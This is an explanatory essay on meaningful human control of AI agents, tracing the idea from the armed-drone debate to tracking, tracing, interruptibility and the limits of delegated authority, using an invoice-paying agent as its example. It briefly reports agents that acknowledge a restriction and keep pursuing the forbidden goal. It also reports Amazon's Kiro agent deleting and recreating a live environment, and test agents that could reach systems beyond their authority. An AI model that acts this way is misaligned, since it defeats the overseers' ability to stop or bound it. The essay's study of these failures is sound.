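# Meaningful human control of AI systems: what it requires and how each requirement can fail

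## Where the demand for human control came from

Meaningful human control is control that lets people determine what an automated system does and justifies holding them responsible for it. The phrase comes from arms control. A British campaign group brought it into use in 2013, in an argument about armed drones, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. "Meaningful" is the most important word in the phrase, because an army or a firm can put a person in charge of a machine without giving them the ability to change what it does.

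### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks in several steps as well as answer questions. The model is a program that takes in text or images and produces text; by itself it cannot open a file or move money. Ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, passes the model its instructions and checks its output for requests in a set format, such as a request to look up a supplier or send a payment. When the scaffold finds a request, it runs the matching tool, a small program that might query a database or contact a bank's payment service. It then returns the result to the model as new text, the model produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or some limit stops it. The tools need credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) to get into other systems, and the agent can use whatever access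 those credentials give.

When a model only answers questions, a person reads each answer and decides whether to believe it and act on it. An agent acts without that review, so its mistakes take effect as it makes them and feed into its next steps. Some, like a transfer to a fraudster's account, are hard to undo. Outsiders can also influence what an agent does through the documents it reads, because the model receives them as text alongside its instructions.

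A firm might let an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads 400 invoices a day, checks them against the firm's orders, and can pay up to €5,000 on each without asking anybody, so it could pay out as much as €2 million a day. The developer is whoever built the system, the deployer is the firm that uses it, and the operator is the accounts clerk who supervises it day to day. The agent's authority is what it is entitled to do on the firm's behalf, and its permissions are what the software and the bank let it do. The two may not match. For example, an agent with authority to pay €5,000 may hold credentials that allow payments of €50,000.

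### An argument about armed drones

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it would be only a small technical step to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without referring to higher human authority. The note said this would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

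Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, compared the pledge with the doctrine in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that "human control" alone ruled out very little, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

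The idea spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In November 2013, Article 36 put the phrase to the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* asked them at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) recount in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that the phrase emerged as a major theme of the states' first talks on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), says the phrase appeals because it is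 easy to grasp, is ambiguous enough to bridge opposed positions, and spares delegates the hopeless job of defining where automation ends and autonomy begins.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014 that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks" when they spoke of meaningful human control, so some might mean control over weapon systems in general and others control over certain critical functions. Article 36 (2016) explained why it matters that control applies to individual attacks. The law of war requires human judgment about each attack, but when a machine operates over a wide area for a long time, the whole operation can be treated as a single "attack", with one judgment at the start covering events that nobody could foresee. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time mean less control.

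The invoice agent raises the same problem. A manager might control each payment, each day's run of 400, or only the decision to install the agent. In all three cases, the firm could truthfully say that a human controls its payments.

Eighty-four countries took part in the treaty's fifth meeting on the subject, in April 2018. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, saw significant convergence on the need for new law to retain meaningful human control, though she wrote for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted that law. According to ICT4Peace (2018), the August session ran eight hours over, and the expert group rejected both a binding treaty and a political declaration, choosing instead to continue its existing mandate. Some states had argued for more talks because there was no common understanding of human control, so the phrase's vagueness, which had helped it spread, also gave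 governments a reason to delay.

The group did agree on ten possible guiding principles that year. According to SIPRI's summary, one of them is that humans must continue to exercise responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems. This principle keeps someone answerable but does not specify what that person must be able to know or do. The talks have continued since.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

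The United States had its own formula five months before Article 36 published. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, set policy for autonomy in weapons. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number. Both require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

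The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Gubrud (2015) complained that readers had widely mistaken the 2012 version for a moratorium. The directive also requires other controls, including realistic testing, trained operators and clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break off or request further input from its operator.

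The directive does not explain what "appropriate" means. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again failed to clarify the term, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity. In an August 2018 white paper, the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and setting. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" as the more general word, but conceded that any such adjective is vague until someone specifies the elements of control.

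That concession seems right, and it suggests that the choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more than the adjective attached to either. A commander can exercise judgment hours before a weapon fires, when deciding where and why to use it. But a person has control only while the system responds to them, however good their judgment was.

The directive also explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities and all autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it applies to an agent that pays invoices at most by analogy.

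### In, on and out of the loop

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. The looser terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" make much the same distinctions and also apply to office software.

| Position of the human | Weapon | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Engages only the targets that an operator has selected ("semi-autonomous") | The clerk approves each payment before it leaves |
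| On the loop | Selects its own targets, while an operator can step in and stop it ("operator-supervised") | The agent pays; the clerk watches and can halt it |
| Out of the loop | Selects and engages targets with no operator supervising | The agent pays; the clerk reads the bank statement later |

A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch. Choosing a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as selecting a target. By that standard, a manager who tells the agent to pay all valid invoices under €5,000 has selected a class of payments but no particular payment.

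A US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Spanish-language version, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so a successor to the 2023 directive may already exist. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

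A person can be in the loop without having control. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate this with a case they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person is fully in the loop, since no shot happens without the press, but doesn't know what the light means and so never has a reason to hold back. Article 36 makes the same point in one of the two founding premises of its 2016 paper, which is that pressing a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, without awareness of what is going on, is not human control in any substantive sense.

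Office work can unintentionally put a clerk in the same position as a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light goes on. A clerk who must approve 400 invoices in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the screen shows only a name, an amount and a green tick, the clerk is just responding to the tick.

A person who approves no individual action may still have a good deal of control. By Horowitz and Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets too fast for anyone to approve each shot. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and watch it so that they can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre use such cases to argue against stricter definitions of human control. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had asked that commanders have full awareness of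 the target area and a means of rapidly aborting an attack, a standard that even catapults and slings never met. Horowitz and Scharre's own definition asks for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon, and trained operators.

This is a fair objection to demanding perfect knowledge, but a weaker one to demanding a way to stop, at least for software. Although nobody can call back a thrown stone, a firm can often cancel a payment that is still in a queue, and stopping the agent prevents it from making more.

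### Cars, hiring and other civilian uses

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the demand for meaningful human control of weapons into a general theory. They argue that having a person present is not enough. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. Someone with the right information may still be unable to respond in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Blaming someone who lacked control is also unfair and hard to uphold in court. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. Tracing requires that its outcomes lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

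They extend the account to self-driving cars, and mention a driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for a piece of the sky. The driver's presence did not prevent the crash. Hiring software can produce a less visible version of the same failure. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top twenty. The recruiter makes every job offer but has no influence over the 980 applicants the program has already excluded.

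*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* favours human certification of the technology over human control. It treats the whole debate as one about dividing roles between people and machines, and points out that designers often cannot tell which of the two should be in charge, for example in self-driving cars. Certification would help with the car that cannot see a truck. But a certificate records how a system performed in tests, and it gives the clerk no way to stop a bad payment when the system is in use.

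### Seven criteria

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that control has to work through mechanisms before, during and after a system's use. For AI agents the demand comes down to seven criteria. Four concern the system:

1. The deployer limits the agent's authority to what its task requires.
2. Components outside the model enforce the agent's permissions, so that a forbidden action fails whatever the model produces.
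3. People can establish afterwards what the agent did, on whose authority and with what effect.
4. People can halt the agent, including any actions it has queued or delegated, in time to prevent harm.

Three concern people and institutions:

5. The people who hold these controls have the time, knowledge and standing to use them.
6. Identifiable people and institutions answer for what the agent does.
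7. A society can exclude a use of AI that it judges unacceptable, even when that use pays.

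## What makes control meaningful

Anyone who accepts the seven criteria still needs a reason to think that a system meeting them would be under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw this reason from work on free will, in which philosophers have long asked how much control people need over their own actions to deserve praise or blame. They start with one person acting alone, then extend the account to people who act through machines, which leads them to tracking and tracing.

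### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of "guidance control" is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if ordinary causes fully explain it. Some opponents of this view think responsibility requires a special human power to act outside the chain of causes. A machine presumably lacks that power, so on their view, delegating a decision to one might leave nobody responsible for it. A compatibilist can instead ask whether the process behind an action had the right features, and that process may include a machine.

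Fischer and Ravizza call this process the "mechanism" of a decision, and they set two conditions on it. One is that the mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back, and would act on it, in a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble on the street may know that she ought to go out and help, but her phobia keeps her indoors. She is excused because her mechanism is not responsive enough.

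The mechanism must also be the person's own. She has to believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition because he acts on somebody else's reasons. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin still meets the condition, and she is responsible for the result because she knew the coin was random when she chose to rely on it.

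Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with the mechanism in a single person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the mechanism can also include things outside the mind. They draw on work in cognitive science that treats tools and surroundings as part of how people think, and they propose to count an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. The two conditions then apply to the people and the machine together.

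This step is the easiest to doubt, since a manager cannot see how a model works internally. But the argument does not require software to be literally part of someone's mind. If a manager uses an agent to pay suppliers, we can fairly ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons for and against paying, and whether anybody has taken responsibility for it.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate the first condition using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and he wins again. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know who won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had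 lost.

Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the facts across situations that did not occur. For a fact P and a method M of finding out about it:

- if P were false, M would not lead the person to believe P;
- if P were true, M would lead the person to believe P.

Meaningful human control requires a system to track the relevant facts, which for a weapon might include whether there are children at the target. The system's behaviour must also track people's moral reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed.

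An image classifier described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016 shows how a system can give correct answers for the wrong reason. The program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and gave good results, but it relied only on the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them and the husky pictures did not, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Counting correct answers on similar pictures could not reveal the problem, because wolves and snow went together in those pictures. Conditionals can reveal it because they cover what the program would do if shown a husky in snow or a wolf on grass.

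The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose all of the firm's genuine suppliers use familiar layouts, and the agent has come to rely on layout to decide what to pay. It pays 400 genuine invoices a day without a mistake. But if a fraudster copied a supplier's layout, the agent would pay even though the firm owed nothing. The firm can find this out by sending the agent forged invoices.

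No system follows every fact in every circumstance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probabilities, and say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, though they give no figure. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. They also note that designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Similarly, a firm could accept invoices only through a portal that checks each supplier's identity, so the agent would not have to handle the case it gets wrong.

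### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he causes a crash. We still hold him responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Tracing becomes harder when several people and a machine contribute to the outcome. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, though they can override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this check and then cannot correct a manoeuvre, he may be responsible for the resulting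 collision because he failed to check.

But the pilot also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their duty, that person may be responsible. Designers have a duty to build the system so that users can carry out such checks without undue difficulty.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its likely effects, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody meets both parts of the condition. This leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly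 be held to account. The same could happen in an office where the agent's developer knows that it relies on layouts, while the finance manager, who is responsible for its payments, believes that it checks suppliers.

Scholars disagree about how close to the action a person must be to have meaningful control. Asaro holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda has argued that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place and whether the enemy could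 tamper with its software. Commanders may be unable to assess all of this even if a rule requires them to.

### Whose reasons, and what kind?

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, which on a standard view consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

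Later work on tracking had mostly focused on motivating reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, ranked a driver's reasons from "proximal" ones, such as the intention to steer right, to "distal" ones, such as the plan to get home and go to bed early. Veluwenkamp replies that intentions and plans are the wrong things to track. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, including an overpowering desire for the drug, but they lack control because they cannot act on normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping. So if the appeal of meaningful human control comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account, it has to concern normative reasons. This objection applies to tracking distal plans as much as to tracking proximal intentions.

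Suppose a firm tells its agent to pay small suppliers 90 days late, in breach of their contracts, and the agent does so. The agent tracks the managers' intentions perfectly but does not respond to the fact that the money is due.

Veluwenkamp then raises a problem for this corrected version, in an argument with three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
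2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying them.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to anyone in the same circumstances, and agent-relative if it depends on who has it. "She is my mother" is an agent-relative reason to visit someone, while "the visit would create happiness" is an agent-neutral one. On the classical utilitarian view, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Such reasons cannot single out one person, because everyone shares them. For example, the fact that an invoice is forged counts against paying it for the clerk, the manager and the developer alike, so an AI agent that ignores the forgery fails to track the reasons of all three. If the premises are correct, the account is incompatible with a family of moral theories that includes many forms of consequentialism.

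Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but many moral philosophers would disagree with them. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the account. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system responds to what matters. He finds this last option the most plausible. It also seems to give up the least, since tracking would lose only a task that tracing already performs.

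Engineers can record what people intend, but nobody can give them a complete list of the facts that count for and against an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the underlying norms.

### Control in the service of bad ends

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do wrong. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, both conditions for control are met, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly culpable.

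This verdict is hard to reconcile with a normative reading of tracking, on which the weapon does not respond to the facts that count against the attack. The verdict may still hold if we test the commander and the weapon together. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that can recognise reasons and would sometimes act on them, and a commander who knew that the attack was unlawful could have called it off. Whether a system passes can therefore depend on what we count as part of it.

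### Several people, several kinds of control

"Meaningful human control" may also be too broad a phrase. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it could describe the person, since a radiologist can correct software that reads X-rays and most people cannot. It could also describe the matters people want to decide for themselves, such as who would make a good colleague. "Control" could mean control of the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all. Even for the invoice agent, different people hold these powers.

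| Who | What they can control | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data and the design of the agent | What the firm later connects it to |
| Firm | Spending limits, the list of suppliers, whether to use the agent | How the model arrives at an answer |
| Clerk | Whether to halt a payment or the whole agent | The limits and the training |
| Supplier | The invoices and bank details it submits | Whether anybody reads its complaint |
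| Government | Which uses are legal, and on what terms | Any single payment |

To say whether the agent is under human control, we first have to say whose control we mean and over what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account partly allows for this. For instance, they think a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, not one driver's personal version of them. But their tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who will normally be a developer, a manager or an operator. The condition can therefore be met even if a supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejects has no control over anything.

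### Four design properties

Engineers need more concrete guidance than tracking and tracing provide, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four more specific properties from them. They work through two scenarios: a self-driving car supervised by a driver, and hiring software that scores recorded interviews on applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice.

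1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", and the AI stays inside it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself. This property adds moral limits to the technical ones, much as a hammer can injure a person but ought to be used only on nails. Drawing the limits may include a decision not to use AI for the task.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. A driver who thinks the car is steering, in a car whose software assigns the steering to the driver, is in danger. In hiring, applicants, employers and software need to mean the same thing by "competence".
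3. People have both the ability and the authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. The forward link is a person's awareness, when making a decision, of their responsibility for what the AI will do as a result. The backward link lets others start from an outcome and readily find the human decisions behind it.

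The third property contains a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as an inequality:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

Control authority here means how much control an arrangement permits someone to exercise. Nobody should have authority over something they can't control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. The firm breaks this rule with the clerk who has 72 seconds for each invoice. It holds her responsible for every payment and authorises her to refuse any of them, but she can rarely tell which ones to refuse. She needs fewer invoices, better information or less responsibility, rather than more authority.

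The original tracing condition requires only that a suitable person exists. The backward link also requires that others can find that person, so firms would have to log decisions about design, policy and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition.

They consider a system that completely lacks any of the four properties not to be under meaningful human control, and a system that has all four may still not be. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The evidence for the list is thin, because a group of engineers, designers and philosophers produced it through structured brainstorming and illustrated it with scenarios, but did not measure whether systems with these properties are easier to control.

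### Definitions for a running system

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, begin with the narrower question of what happens when someone gives an agent an order while it is working. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it as it runs, and if it remains as useful as before when nobody sends one. They contrast this with alignment, which trains models to follow human preferences and safety policies. Alignment makes good behaviour more likely, but it does not guarantee that an agent will stop when told to. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal.

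They list five properties that a controllable system should have.

| Property | What it requires | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Higher-ranking commands prevail over lower-ranking goals | A manager's freeze on a supplier overrides the task of clearing the day's invoices |
| Interruptibility | A stop takes effect in time and closes off other routes | The agent cannot complete a halted payment through a second tool or another agent |
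| Runtime enforceability | Controls bind the system during use, whatever its training | The payment service refuses to send €5,001 |
| Persistence | Controls survive long tasks, many exchanges and hostile input | The freeze still holds 300 invoices later, after an email that claims to lift it |
| Auditability | Logs allow people to inspect events and attribute them | The log shows who ordered the freeze and what the agent did next |

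"Authority" in this list is a ranking of commands, not the agent's entitlement to act for the firm.

Li and colleagues present the list as a design target and have not built a system that meets it. They answer the objection that better alignment will make such controls unnecessary by pointing to situations where a system's default behaviour is unsafe or disputed. That seems a good answer. If two managers disagree about whether to pay a supplier, no amount of training can make the agent agree with both, so the firm needs a way to settle the matter and have the agent comply. They also admit that strict controls can block legitimate work, and that someone has to decide who may interrupt or override a system. A ranking of commands works equally well whoever is at the top, and they leave that decision to governance.

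### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Control operates before or during a system's use, through technical or day-to-day operational means. Oversight is either a function of management and governance or something that happens after use, such as an audit, an appeal or a claim for damages.

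Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control. Suppose monitoring software detects that the agent has paid the same supplier six times in an hour. The alert alone won't stop a seventh payment. Someone must be able to block that payment and do so before the agent sends it.

The two also have different prerequisites. Control needs either limits that someone has defined in advance or a person who can judge each case as it arises. It fails when harm arrives faster than anyone can react, when a situation comes up that nobody specified, or when a bored supervisor stops paying attention. Oversight depends above all on detecting failures, and it falls short when nobody can undo them. Staff may also have good career reasons not to report a problem. Where a firm has no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

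coverage × detection × remediation

If a monthly audit examines half of the agent's payments and spots 80% of the bad ones among them, and the firm recovers half of those it spots, it recovers only a fifth of all the bad payments (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2). The other four-fifths stand, even though each step might look reasonable on its own.

The same arrangement can count as either control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe a human inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated factory line. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, she oversees production and corrects its mistakes after the fact. If they form a single system, she is a human in the loop who controls what leaves the factory. Similarly, a clerk who reviews payments before the bank releases them both oversees the agent and controls the firm's spending. Manheim and Homewood regard the choice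 of description as a management decision, but want firms to document it, along with the risks it covers and the ways it can fail. They add that some systems may have no adequate method of supervision.

### Where the approaches come apart

Suppose the hiring software met all five operational properties. The employer could halt it at any moment, its limits would hold, and a log would record every score. The employer still could not tell when to halt it. In the scenario of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the software learned from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The software might give an equally capable applicant a lower score for having a stiffer face or a flatter voice. Tracking catches this because it depends on what the software would do with a different applicant.

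The operational definitions cover a different failure. An invoice agent might respond well to the facts of each invoice, under a finance manager who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. If a supplier then phones to say that criminals have taken over its bank account, 60 payments to that account could be waiting in a queue that nobody can halt. The agent may still count as tracking the relevant facts, though a defender of tracking could object that it never did if it can't respond to such news. Tracking comes with a threshold, and a system above it may still fail in rare cases, which is when people most need to be able to interrupt it. The third of the four design properties partly addresses this gap, since it includes a reasonable mechanism for overruling the AI.

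The approaches also differ in how easy they are to check. An engineer can test a stop button by pressing it and timing the result. Tracking is harder to test because it covers more situations than a firm can try, such as every invoice a fraudster might invent. The firm can only test a sample, and its confidence depends on how imaginatively the testers chose that sample.

The agent that pays small suppliers 90 days late could satisfy almost every requirement on both sides. Its managers understand it, answer for it, and can stop it at any time. Only the normative reading of tracking counts against it, and that reading helps the suppliers only if someone outside the firm can forbid the practice.

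## Limited authority: what the system is entitled to do

The first of the seven criteria is that the deployer limits an agent's authority to what its task requires. A deployer can fail at this even when all its software works as designed, if the software lets the agent do more than the deployer intended.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
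| Capability | What the model could do if nothing stood in its way | Write a valid transfer order for any sum |
| Access | The systems and information within its reach | The invoice mailbox, the order database, the bank's payment service |
| Permission | A right set in software that lets it perform a given action | Credentials that work for transfers of up to €50,000 |
| Authority | What it is entitled to do on the firm's behalf | Pay valid invoices of up to €5,000 |
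| Autonomy | How much it does without asking a person | Pay all 400 invoices a day unasked |

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish a system's own capabilities from what its surroundings add. They call the available means of acting on the world "affordances" and the authorisations to use those means "permissions", a term that covers both permission and authority as the table defines them.

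A model that can write a correct bank transfer order has the capability to pay, but it has no access to the bank if its computer has no network connection. With a connection and a login that only lets it view balances, it has access but no permission to pay. A system can also have access to things it has no authority to use. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a live internet connection so they could download tools. AISI meant them to attack only a simulated network, but the connection also let them reach outside systems they had no authority to interact with.

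Authority is also different from autonomy. A purchasing agent might be entitled to sign €1 million contracts if a director approves each one, while a stationery agent buys €20 of paper without asking anybody. The purchasing agent has far more authority but less autonomy.

When a system has the authority to act but lacks the technical permission, the result is usually delay, as when an agent is entitled to pay an invoice but its password has expired. It is more dangerous for a system to have permission to do something it has no authority to do.

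### The AWS outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the system ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, and Reuters relayed the report in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

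Amazon disputes much of the newspaper's account. It blames user error, in particular "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and calls the claim of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action, but that an engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a company assigns to a person or program.

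The two sides disagree about how serious the event was and what to blame for it. But even in Amazon's account, permission exceeded authority, since the role allowed more than the company had expected. Amazon adds that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true, but companies often give experienced staff wider permissions than they have authority to use, and rely on them to know the difference. According to Techstrong.it, AWS had given its AI systems permissions comparable to those of human IT staff. Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which limits what anyone can do alone, whether or not the AI was at fault.

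### The parts of a grant

A manager who tells an agent to "pay the invoices" has left most of its authority undefined. A usable grant has six parts.

| Part | A grant to the invoice agent | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle debts for goods and services that the firm has received | The agent pays for a delivery that never came |
| Objects | Approved suppliers, at the bank details on file | The agent pays a stranger |
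| Amount | €5,000 a payment and €50,000 a day | Hundreds of small payments add up to a ruinous one |
| Duration | Until 31 December, unless the firm renews it | An agent from a trial project is still paying two years later |
| Power to delegate | Only for reading and sorting invoices | Another agent makes payments that nobody knows about |
| Revocation | The clerk or the finance manager can withdraw it at once | The agent goes on paying after the firm has changed its mind |

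The amount shows how much one missing part can matter. With only a limit on each payment, the agent can pay out €2 million on its worst day. A daily ceiling of €50,000 cuts this to a fortieth. If the fault continues until somebody notices it, the most the firm can lose is:

days until someone notices × the smaller of (daily ceiling) and (payments per day × limit per payment)

Over the 20 working days between monthly audits, that comes to €1 million with the ceiling and €40 million without it. The ceiling makes slow detection less costly, but still expensive. It also restricts ordinary work. All 400 invoices fit under €50,000 only if they average €125 or less. If they average €1,000, the agent has to stop after 50 and leave the other 350 to somebody else.

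A grant can also go out of date without anyone changing its wording. Nguyen (2026) argues in the opinion essay *Who May Command?* that any change in an agent's tools, data access, objective, surroundings or degree of autonomy changes its power and needs renewed authorisation. By that rule, connecting the invoice agent to a second bank account would require new authorisation, even if the €5,000 limit stayed the same.

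### What agency law offers

In agency law, a principal has another person, the agent, act on their behalf and under their control, as a client does with a lawyer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law and the economics of delegation to AI. It cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that the purposes for which a delegate may use a power are narrower than those for which the delegate could use it. In the vocabulary above, a person's authority, like a machine's, is narrower than their permission.

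Actual authority is the authority a principal gives an agent by words or conduct, including authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims. It always needs interpretation. Kolt takes an example from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to or how to advertise. A human agent is legally expected to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and in some circumstances to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their user's goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

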